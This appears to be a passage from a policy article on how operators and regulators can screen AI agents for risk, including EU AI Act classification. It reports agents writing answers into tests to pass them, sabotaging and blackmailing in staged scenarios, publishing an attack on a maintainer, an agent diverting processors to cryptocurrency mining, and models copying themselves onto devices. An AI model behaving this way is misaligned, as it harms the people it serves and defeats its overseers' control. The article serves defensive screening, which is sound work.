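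An agent that can't edit files will never make an unsafe edit, so Bisconti and colleagues also scored agents on harmless requests in their benchmark. When they ran GPT-5.3 Codex inside OpenAI's own coding software, its rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but it also almost stopped making legitimate changes. Operators who test an agent likewise need to include harmless requests before they treat a low failure rate as evidence of safety.

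### Are the scenarios too contrived?

A sceptic could say that these experiments are traps and have little to do with an agent that changes hotel bookings. The researchers invent an unusual conflict, place the incriminating emails where the agent will find them, and revise the script until something goes wrong.

Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately searched for failures and tailored some details to the models they tested. They therefore present their rates as rough estimates and warn that a model with a low rate may simply not have been tested in the scenario that would make it fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test.

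Similar incidents have happened outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues cite a case in which a maintainer of matplotlib, a programming library, rejected a change proposed by an agent built on OpenClaw. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred during real use. Contrived tests can also understate the risk. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as its models showed when they broke into real organisations' systems.

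The sceptic is right about frequency. Nobody can estimate how often an ordinary agent will misbehave from a scenario designed to produce failures or a list of 24 incidents, because nobody counted the uneventful tasks around them. The real cases are more useful for showing what to look for. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its break-ins had any goal beyond the exercise they had been given. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own, but had seen it misbehave to complete difficult tasks. For a company deploying an agent today, an agent that will do almost anything to finish a task is a more pressing worry than one with a secret plan.

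### Four signs an operator can see

Screening has to rely on features of the job, because an operator cannot observe a model's goals and the model's own account of them is unreliable. Anthropic first explained the break-ins by citing what Claude had written about its beliefs, and later said it should not have relied on that.

Judging success by a proxy is the feature with the best evidence behind it. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared three commercial coding agents on clear problems and on ambiguous ones, where the tests reject some answers that a reasonable reader would accept. On the clear problems, the agents wrote the expected answers straight into the program in at most 2.1% of cases. On the ambiguous ones they did so in 22.2% to 44.4%. (Those rates are all multiples of one ninth, so there may have been few ambiguous problems.)

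In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), cheating also varied by task. No agent cheated on one mathematics test, but an automatic check flagged most runs on another benchmark. Cheating varied by model too. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run, while the two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. An operator can't easily measure such differences during a quick screen, but it can ask how its measure of success might rise without the work improving.

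The evidence on open-ended objectives is weaker. "Make a profit" sets no limit on methods, and the Vending-Bench agents used some objectionable ones. But the simulation also scored them on their bank balance, so that proxy may have caused the behaviour. The break-ins allow a cleaner comparison. None of the prompts in those exercises specified which systems the model could attack. When Anthropic reran parts of Claude Opus 4.7's transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often. Gui also cites audits in which naming the forbidden sources in the prompt reduced cheating. Written limits seem to help, although they don't stop every model.

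The evidence that long chains of unreviewed steps add risk is mostly indirect. In *Boiling the Frog*, risky requests succeeded more often after a few harmless ones than at the start. GPT-5.3 Codex made the unsafe change in 72% of the slowest-building sequences, compared with 23.1% overall. But a user was present at every turn, so these results show the effect of accumulated context and pressure, not of working alone. Anthropic's break-ins happened during runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, but nobody has shown that shorter runs would have been safer. The better reason to ask about unreviewed steps is that a person who reads the steps has a chance to notice a problem.

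Learning from feedback during use has the weakest support as a warning sign. The argument for it is an analogy with training, where rewards have been shown to shape behaviour, and the vending-machine agent learned too little from feedback. But a system can adapt to a score even if its model never changes, because its operator can change its instructions. Suppose the hotel chain counts how many conversations its booking agent closes without help from staff, and every month keeps whichever version of the instructions gives the highest count. A version that leads the agent to tell guests that a change has gone through when it hasn't may score highest, and the chain would then keep it without anyone having decided to mislead guests.

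That agent should get a "yes" on this question, even though it would get a "no" on the previous one once the chain had limited its account and its mail tool. A workable rule is to answer "yes" *if the operator judges the system by a number and nobody regularly checks how the system got that number*. The operator should also answer "yes" if it cannot say when the job is finished or which methods are off limits. A coding assistant may get a "no" if an engineer reads every change it makes and does more than look at the test results.

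### Why "no" is hard to establish

Reviewers can check a system's access to the internet, money or computing power by inspecting its connections, accounts and spending limits. No equivalent inspection exists for "ways nobody intended", because nobody can list them in advance.

Testing the agent's behaviour gives only limited assurance. If a model behaves well in all 20 runs of a scenario, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 16%, by the 95% interval that Lynch and colleagues use. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,800 runs without a failure. Even at a rate of one in 1,000, an agent that handles 1,000 bookings a day would fail about once a day. These estimates also apply only if the test resembles the agent's actual work. In Gui's experiment, the two tasks on which no model cheated were among the easiest, so an agent that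 cheats whenever it gets stuck could pass a trial on easy cases.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like those in a test makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in other situations. An operator who buys a model usually cannot tell which tests resemble the scenarios it was trained on.

A "no" is therefore most defensible when the task is narrow and takes only a few steps, and a person checks the work against what was wanted. Even then, the answer can still be wrong. The models that mislabelled transcripts had a closed, single-step task with two permitted answers. Nobody was scoring them and they learned nothing from one call to the next, so a screen based on the four signs would probably have cleared them. Only somebody who reread the transcripts would have found the wrong labels, and organisations use automated labellers to avoid that rereading.

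## Can it acquire money, computing power or access?

A hotel chain can find out how much money its agents can spend, even though it can't list every way they might misbehave. If a purchasing agent orders towels and cleaning supplies with a prepaid card that holds $2,000, a bad order can cost the chain at most $2,000. The possible loss is unknown if the agent can also apply for credit in the chain's name.

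Resources also expand what an agent can do. An agent with money can buy a tool that its operator never gave it, and one that finds an administrator's password can do whatever the administrator can. The operator's list of the agent's affordances is then out of date, even though the operator changed nothing.

An older and more disputed reason to ask about resources is that they help with almost any goal. If so, a system might seek them whatever its developers trained it to do.

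### The argument from instrumental convergence

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers take care to prevent it. One of its examples is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. More computing power would let it look further ahead, and it can't win if someone has switched it off. Omohundro expected that, without special precautions, such a robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself.

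Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. Bostrom argued that a few instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents with quite different final goals would tend to pursue resources.

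Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. Its core is a counting argument. Suppose an agent has $100 and can either spend it now on one particular item or keep it and later choose among three others. Pick the agent's goal at random by drawing a reward for each of the four outcomes, independently and from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome has a one-in-four chance of having the highest reward, so keeping the money is the best choice three times in four. If keeping the money allows *n* outcomes instead of three, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1).

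The theorem holds even if the rewards are not drawn independently. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the highest reward lies behind the second choice. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, a choice that leaves more options open is optimal for most goals in this sense. Being switched off usually leaves an agent only one outcome, so for most goals the best plan avoids it.

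The result is about having more options, which is not quite the same as having more power. Turner and colleagues measure the power of a position as the best result an agent can achieve from it, averaged over possible goals. In an appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, they give an example in which a step to a position with a power of 3/4 is less likely to be optimal than a step to a position with a power of 2/3.

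### What the critics leave standing

The counting argument gives all goals equal weight, but developers don't pick goals at random. If they have trained an agent to want the one item that the first choice leads to, it will buy that item, no matter how many other options it gives up. The argument also assumes that the agent always finds the best plan, which no real system does.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, that preserve its current desires and that give it more choices later. He finds no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources, because an agent with random desires could as easily dislike a future in which it is rich as like one. Gallow concludes that these biases give at best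 weak support to Bostrom's view that superintelligent machines would probably cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad (2024) makes a related objection in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show*. People cite the theorems as grounds for fearing that AI systems will disempower humanity. Disempowering humanity would take enormous power, and a proof that agents prefer to keep their options open does not show that they would seek that much.

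These objections seriously weaken the argument as a forecast of catastrophe, but they weaken the case for a screening question much less. That case needs only two modest claims. The first is that more money, computing power or access would help with many of the tasks organisations give to agents. Those tasks are far from random, and a bigger budget would probably make few office jobs harder. The second, which neither Gallow nor Thorstad disputes, is that an agent that misbehaves for any reason, including incompetence, can do more damage with $100,000 than with $100.

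### Spending a budget and enlarging it

A fixed budget limits the damage an agent can do, even if the limit is high. That limit disappears if the agent can enlarge its own budget, so screening should distinguish between the two cases.

| Resource | Using what the operator gave it | Acquiring more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Paying from a prepaid card | Taking credit, or spending what it earns |
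| Accounts | Ordering through an existing supplier account | Signing up with a new supplier, bank or payment service |
| Computing power | Running jobs within a quota | Renting more machines |
| Access | Using its own login | Finding passwords, or getting more rights for its login |
| Copies | Running as a single agent | Starting more copies of itself |
| Help | Writing to a named colleague | Hiring a freelancer, or passing work to outside agents |

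Some resources are easy to overlook. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is a form of credit. An agent that runs a shop and restocks it from the revenue has no fixed budget, because each sale adds to what it can spend. People's help is also a resource, and it doesn't always cost money. Claude Mythos 5, for example, used fake accounts to try to pressure a developer into approving its code.

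The purchasing agent may be able to do several of these things without having permission to do any of them. For example, a supplier's checkout page might offer 30 days' credit to any business customer, and an agent that can make payments there could probably also buy on credit.

### Mining cryptocurrency during training

The best-known case of an agent putting resources to its own use comes from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model built for programming and other work with tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from ROME's training servers. They included attempts to reach the internal network, as well as traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations.

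The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the logs, they saw that the agent itself had started the actions responsible. It had diverted graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, to mining cryptocurrency. It had also opened a connection to an outside computer, which could have weakened the team's control. Nobody had prompted the agent to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

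This incident is stronger evidence than a staged test because nobody designed the situation to tempt the agent. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, though. *Let It Flow* calls such behaviours "instrumental side effects", but the account of the incident quotes none of the agent's reasoning and doesn't mention any use of the proceeds. An agent that mined coins to do its tasks better would need some way to spend them. The agent was learning by trial and error, and may simply have reproduced something from its training data. The account also doesn't give the amount of computing power or money involved.

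Whatever the agent's motive, a quota would not have prevented the mining, because the agent used processors that the team had already set aside for training. It turned computing power into money. Operators who limit how much of a resource an agent can use therefore also need some record of what the agent uses it for. The warning came from the firewall, and the team's training measurements had shown no sign of trouble.

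### Can a model copy itself?

Self-replication is the most extreme kind of acquisition, because every working copy adds computing power and someone has to find and stop each one. To copy itself, a model needs its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a machine to run them on.

UK AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench that breaks self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. The first five models the institute tested could rent cloud machines and take weights from places with simple security, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

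UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on a subset of 11 task families rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025. The leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. UK AISI considered them unlikely to manage the whole process in the real world, where they would have to complete every step in order without anyone noticing. The tested models are now more than a year old, and current ones would probably score higher.

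The tests use simulated payment and cloud services where possible, and they measure the steps separately. UK AISI therefore concludes only that a model that can't do all the steps probably can't replicate, since a model that can do each step might still fail to put them together. This is a sensible way to build a screen because it accepts false alarms to avoid misses. But the tests become less useful as models improve, because they can't clear a model that passes all of them.

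*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the research group Palisade, reports the first experiment in which a model carried out the full sequence, breaking into a machine and installing a copy of itself that then did the same.

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested much cheaper hardware. The two Anthropic researchers found that a small model could get itself or a similar model running on 8 of 9 types of device, and warned that small models might be only months away from being able to spread across household electronics such as television boxes. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes the other tests. In a simulated network of eight Android devices, GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, completed the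 copying process on all eight in four of five trials. In a separate test, a smaller model ran across 15 real television boxes at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, which means a 1,000-token answer takes about 43 minutes.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected with some justification that the experiments involved no hacking and no self-replication. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, and they were too small to run the model that directed the copying, so that model ran on a separate server. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged both limits and called their result an upper bound on success in the real world. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can do the technical work of moving a model onto unfamiliar devices, but poor evidence that a copy could survive there and spread by itself.

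Few operators need to worry about an agent copying its own weights. The hotel chain's agents reach their model through the developer's online service, so they have no access to the weights. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own servers should check whether the agent can read the weights file. For everyone else, the more ordinary problem is an agent that can start more sessions of the same model and run up the bill.

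### Who asks about money now

Consumer agents that can spend money are now common. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect, and *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that the company had opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Meta offers a rival agent, Muse. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (Reuters, 2025) reports that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling said they were preparing to trial agents with retail customers. Such an agent might move idle cash into an account that pays more interest.

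Demand for AI that acts by itself within goals its user has set could be considerable. Research for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, found that about 20% of UK consumers, or 11 million adults, are likely to use it, according to *FCA's Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm Freeths. People often overstate what they will do, so this is only a rough guide.

In late November, the FCA published its expectations for companies in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. A company whose agent does these things may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. The regulator also asks financial firms to prepare for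 customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

This question works as a screen, and its answer can change over time. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that a product which only presents financial information could become regulated when its developer adds functions.

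But the FCA is protecting consumers, so its question sorts agents differently from an alignment screen. The FCA is concerned with a savings agent that moves a customer's cash between two of her own accounts, which acquires nothing, but not with a programming agent that can enlarge its own resources by renting servers on its employer's credit card. Other regulators may cover some of the gap for consumers. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement by the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents. An employer's programming agent isn't a personal agent, so the employer has to do its own screening.

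According to Business Quarter, the FCA advises consumers that they can approve each transaction or let the agent operate within limits set in advance. Approval works well for a few large purchases. Someone who has to approve 50 small ones a day will probably stop reading the requests, so a limit that the bank enforces is safer in that case.

### A version with limits that someone can check

For a quick screen, an operator could ask: *could this system, without a person's approval, end up with more money, computing power, access or help than we gave it?* To answer, the operator writes down a limit for each kind of resource:

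- **Money:** the most the agent can spend or commit in a month, including credit and subscriptions
- **Accounts:** which accounts it can open, which for most agents should be none
- **Computing power:** its quota, and who gets the usage records
- **Access:** the rights of its login, the date they expire, and whether it can create or change any login
- **Copies:** how many can run at once
- **Help:** which people and agents it can pay or instruct

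The answer is "no" if something outside the agent enforces every limit and somebody has tried to exceed each one and failed. A card issuer that declines payments over the limit counts as enforcement, but telling the agent in its instructions to stay under the limit doesn't.

The purchasing agent would get a "yes" at first, because it can accept a supplier's offer of credit. The chain could ask its suppliers to turn off credit for that account, and limit the agent to a card that holds $2,000 a month and refuses recurring charges. If the other limits hold, the answer becomes "no", and the agent can waste at most $24,000 a year. In the earlier example with 500 systems, screening was worth its cost only if a miss did at least about $43,000 of harm, so this agent's spending alone would not justify a review. A spending limit doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as the agent leaking the guest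 list.

The limits also have to cover all of an operator's agents together. If 200 agents each have a card for $2,000 a month and share a flaw, the operator could lose $400,000 before the first statement arrives. A form that covers only one agent will not show this combined risk, so whoever collects the forms has to add up the limits.

Some agents will get a "yes" whatever limits their operators set, because their job is to acquire resources. An investment agent is supposed to make money, and an agent that manages a company's cloud servers has to rent more when traffic rises. The limits still determine how much can go wrong before a person has to approve the next step, so a reviewer can use them to decide which of these agents to examine first.

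## How do laws sort AI systems by what they are used for?

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what they are for. An agent that orders towels with a card that holds $2,000 a month can waste at most $24,000 a year, but that limit doesn't affect its tier. Ordering towels is not on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the agent would avoid the strictest duties even if its card held $2 million. A program that ranks job applicants faces those duties even if it has no money and no internet access.

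Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider also classifies the system before it goes on the market, and national authorities can check the classification later. An organisation that uses the system in its work, such as the hotel chain, is a deployer.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) draws the tiers as a pyramid. Banned practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, then systems that only have transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images. Everything else is at the bottom and unregulated. (The Act sorts the general-purpose models inside these systems separately, partly by the computing power that went into training them.)

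### Six questions in order

| Question | If yes | If no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Is it an AI system? | Go to 2 | The Act does not apply |
| 2. Is the practice banned? | Nobody may sell or use it for that | Go to 3 |
| 3. Is it a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself? | High-risk, if the product needs an outside check | Go to 4 |
| 4. Does Annex III list its use? | Go to 5 | Not high-risk |
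| 5. Does an exemption apply? | Go to 6 | High-risk |
| 6. Does it profile people? | High-risk | Not high-risk, but the provider must document and register it |

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that applies formulas somebody typed in would normally fall outside this definition. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act also excludes military systems, as well as research and testing before a system goes on the market. The testing exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions. It isn't obvious whether it covers a security test during which a model breaks into a real company's network, as happened in tests at Anthropic and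 OpenAI.

The bans cover practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and treating them badly in unrelated settings, or indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build a recognition database. Many depend on the setting. Software that infers people's emotions from their faces is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but elsewhere it is usually legal and classed as high-risk.

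The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Unusually, they also cover providers who never intended such images. A provider breaks the law if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system and it has no reasonable safeguards to prevent them. This test is close to a question about the system's affordances, whereas the rest of the Act relies mostly on purposes.

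### Safety components

A system is high-risk by the product route if it meets two conditions. It must be a product that certain EU laws cover, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules.

Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a patient's vein, needs such a check. Software that stops the pump when the dose looks too high is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent harm. Software that predicts when the pump will need cleaning is there for convenience, and the 2026 amendment excludes systems used only for convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The cleaning software is therefore a safety component if a fault in it could stop the pump during treatment.

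So this route depends on the consequences of failure as well as the purpose, which makes it a better screen for accidents than a purpose test alone. But it only covers products that already have their own safety laws. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing from before the amendment became law, warns that the Commission's draft guidelines interpret the outside-check condition broadly, which would bring in substantially more systems.

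### The list in Annex III

Most office software can only become high-risk through Annex III, an appendix to the Act that lists sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential services, such as credit and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) explain that a system in one of these areas must also have one of the specific uses listed under that area. The list is exhaustive, so a use that isn't on it cannot be high-risk by this route, whatever harm it might do.

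In the draft's examples, a system's classification depends heavily on who uses it and for what. A tool that suggests changes to an applicant's CV and shows them only to the applicant is not high-risk, but a tool that scores the same CV for the employer is. The two could run on the same model and make much the same comparison between the CV and the job description. Similarly, a system that estimates whether a person will repay a loan is on the list, but one that uses a company's balance sheet to estimate whether the company will repay is not.

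### Four exemptions, and the profiling rule

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) sets out four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough. The provider must intend the system to:

- (a) perform "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting school applications by the grade the child would enter
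- (b) "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", such as flagging contradictions in a finished report
- (c) detect "decision-making patterns or deviations from prior decision-making patterns", such as anomalies in a teacher's past grading, as long as the provider does not mean it to replace or influence the previously completed human assessment "without proper human review"
- (d) perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" that is relevant to a use in Annex III, such as showing a benefits officer which legal provisions apply

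A provider that meets a condition doesn't have to prove separately that the risk is low. The European Commission interprets the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, among other things. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a narrow procedural task, but labelling them "useful" or "less useful" is not, because the label is a judgement that could affect the decision.

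A system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Using people's age or height to predict how well they will do a job is profiling, but grouping them by age or height isn't necessarily.

This rule can apply to a system that profiles people its provider did not have in mind. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses AI to check whether its hiring decisions depart from past practice, which appears to meet condition (c). But the company loses the exemption because the system also profiles the recruiters who held the interviews by evaluating their personal characteristics.

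### A CV-ranking tool that "only prepares"

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads the 300 CVs a hotel has received for a receptionist's job and ranks the applicants by how well they fit the job description. The terms of service state that the tool only prepares the files, and that a recruiter can read every CV and makes every decision. The company concludes that its tool performs a preparatory task under condition (d) and is not high-risk.

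The first four questions are easy. The tool infers a ranking from the text of the CVs, so it is an AI system. Ranking applicants is not a banned practice, though reading their emotions from interview videos could be. The tool is not part of a regulated product. Annex III lists recruitment, including analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates, so the tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies.

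The CV-ranking system does not meet condition (d), because the European Commission accepts a system as preparatory if it gives the decision-maker general information, but not if it evaluates the particular case, and a ranking evaluates every applicant. It also fails condition (a), since the draft excludes systems that assign a score or a ranking. Conditions (b) and (c) require that a person has already finished the assessment, and nobody has read the CVs yet.

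Even if a regulator accepted that ranking was preparatory, the tool would still be high-risk under the last question, because it uses personal data to evaluate how well each applicant would do a job, which is profiling.

In one of its examples, the draft classifies a tool that names the "top 5 candidates" as high-risk, even though recruiters may ignore it, because they rely on the ranking as a primary input. This seems right. A recruiter with 300 applications and one afternoon to review them will probably read only the first 20, so the software has in effect rejected the applicant in 280th place.

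The company could get a lower tier by building a different product. The draft exempts a tool that only organises the information in CVs and stores it in a database for recruiters to search. (It calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the clause on preparatory tasks, so even its writers may find the two hard to tell apart.) It classifies a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and the tool then searches CV databases and produces a shortlist. A database whose search box shows the best matches first has features of both. Its provider would be wise to assume it is high-risk, since the draft emphasises how far the output shapes who gets considered.

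A high-risk tool can still be offered, but its provider will have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight. The European Parliament and Council say these requirements address risks that include bias and unpredictable model behaviour. The tier therefore brings some alignment scrutiny, although lawmakers designed it mainly to protect people's health, safety and rights.

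### Why a disclaimer doesn't settle the matter

Classification under Annex III depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A provider might therefore hope to change its system's tier by describing the system differently.

The European Commission judges a system's intended purpose by reading all of the provider's materials together. If they present the system as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. For example, terms of service that forbid hiring decisions don't exclude that use if the website shows a recruiter using the product to choose between candidates.

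This matters most for general-purpose assistants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) interprets the passage as creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers advertise their products for human resources or legal research, and thinks the presumption may be hard to escape.

The Commission's position is useful for screening because a provider can no longer avoid scrutiny by staying vague. But it stretches the text of the Act, which distinguishes the intended purpose from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The draft guidelines give particular weight to whether a high-risk use is feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities, which sounds more like the test for misuse. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

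Suppose an assistant's provider does exclude hiring clearly and everywhere, but a manager at a hotel chain pastes in 300 CVs anyway and asks for the best ten. By changing the system's purpose, the chain may become the provider of a high-risk system, and would then have to meet requirements for software it did not build. The original provider would not have to hand over its documentation, because it had clearly ruled out such uses. It is fair that the law puts responsibility on the party that chose the use, but that party may know very little about how the model behaves.

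Adding a person to the process does not lower a system's tier either. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. The high-risk tier also requires human oversight, so it would be odd if promising oversight were enough to leave the tier. What people do matters only as evidence about the system's task. For example, it may help to show that somebody had completed the work before the system polished it.

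Splitting a system into parts does not exempt it. Suppose the CV company divides its tool into one module that extracts work histories, a second that scores them and a third that sorts the scores. The first might qualify for an exemption by itself, but the draft treats the three as one system because together they influence who gets the job. The draft applies the same rule to agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. An invoice-filing agent that runs alongside the hiring system but is unrelated to it should fall outside this rule. However, another paragraph denies the exemptions to parts of "complex interconnected systems", and that wording is loose enough to leave some doubt.

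These details could still change. The Commission collected comments until 23 July 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### What changed in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

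The main reason was that the supporting material was late. Companies that follow an official technical standard are presumed to comply with the Act, but European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The classification guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were also late, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. More than 110 European businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause.

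The delay covers both the classification rules and the duties that follow from them. So as of December 2026, providers are preparing for a screen that does not yet legally apply, and nobody can know how many systems it will miss in practice.

Many systems will also stay exempt from the high-risk duties after the new dates. If a provider has already put a system on the market by then, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council made clear that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that sold one copy in time can keep selling new ones. The CV-ranking company could keep supplying private employers with its old tool for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. AI products change often, so the size of this gap will depend on which changes regulators count as significant.

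The amendment kept the public register of systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3), but shortened the entries. A provider must still explain its reasoning in a written assessment before the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask to see it. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment must describe the system's purpose, explain why its use is on the list, name the condition that applies, and explain why the system does no profiling.

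Keeping the register was a good decision, because it gives regulators a list of exempted systems to sample. If they reviewed 100 of these systems at random and found that 15 should have been classified as high-risk, they would have a rough measure of how well providers apply the exemptions. The sample would not include systems whose providers had wrongly decided at question 4 that their use wasn't listed, because those providers don't have to register.

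The remaining changes mostly narrow or rearrange the high-risk tier. The amendment limited what counts as a safety component and moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's requirements apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

### The American rule for federal agencies

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. The closest equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. M-25-21 covers only the government's own use of AI and excludes national security systems.

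Under M-25-21, an AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. These include legal or other significant effects on someone's civil rights, health, safety, or access to work, credit or government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, safety functions in dams and power grids, and police assessments of the risk an individual poses. An agency can still find that a particular system with a listed use doesn't meet the definition.

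High-impact systems need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to put these practices in place and told them to stop using systems that did not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report its waivers to OMB.

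The American threshold is higher than the European one. In Europe, it is enough that the CV-ranking tool appreciably influences who gets the job. A US federal agency would ask whether the ranking was *a principal basis* for the decision, and could reasonably answer no if its recruiters really did read all 300 CVs. A higher threshold will send fewer systems to a full examination and probably miss more that need one.

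The American rule has the advantage that the agency classifying a system knows what it uses the system for, while a European provider has to predict what its customers will do. But the agency also wants to use the system, and it can decide that the system isn't high-impact, or waive a safeguard if it is. A waiver lifts only the named requirement and leaves the system in its tier, whereas a European exemption removes the system from the tier entirely.

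### The case for sorting by use

The best argument for sorting by use is that much of the harm a system can do depends on what it is used for. A model that makes one mistake in 50 is a nuisance when it recommends restaurants and a serious problem when it decides who gets housing benefit. Testing the model alone would not reveal that difference. Sorting by use also spares most systems, including most of those in the eight sensitive areas, from duties whose burden would outweigh their benefit.

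Sorting by use also gives companies legal certainty. A company needs to know its duties before it spends money on a product, and it can usually say what the product is for long before it can say how the finished system will behave. A system's classification should also be the same throughout the EU. Even a developer can't say with confidence whether its system might pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, and a fine that depended on the answer would be hard to defend in court.

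In practice the certainty is only partial, as Schnitzer and colleagues' comparison with medical devices suggests. The Commission's draft spends 451 numbered paragraphs explaining a single article. Much of that length is examples, which help someone selling a tool that schedules interviews, for instance, to look it up and find that it is exempt. Most of the doubt is about systems that shape a decision without making it, which are common.

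Sorting by use is also largely neutral between technologies. The rule on recruitment applies equally to a small statistical model, a large language model or whatever replaces them, as long as the system meets the definition of an AI system. Companies can't escape the rule by switching methods, and it will go out of date much more slowly than one that named a technique or a model size.

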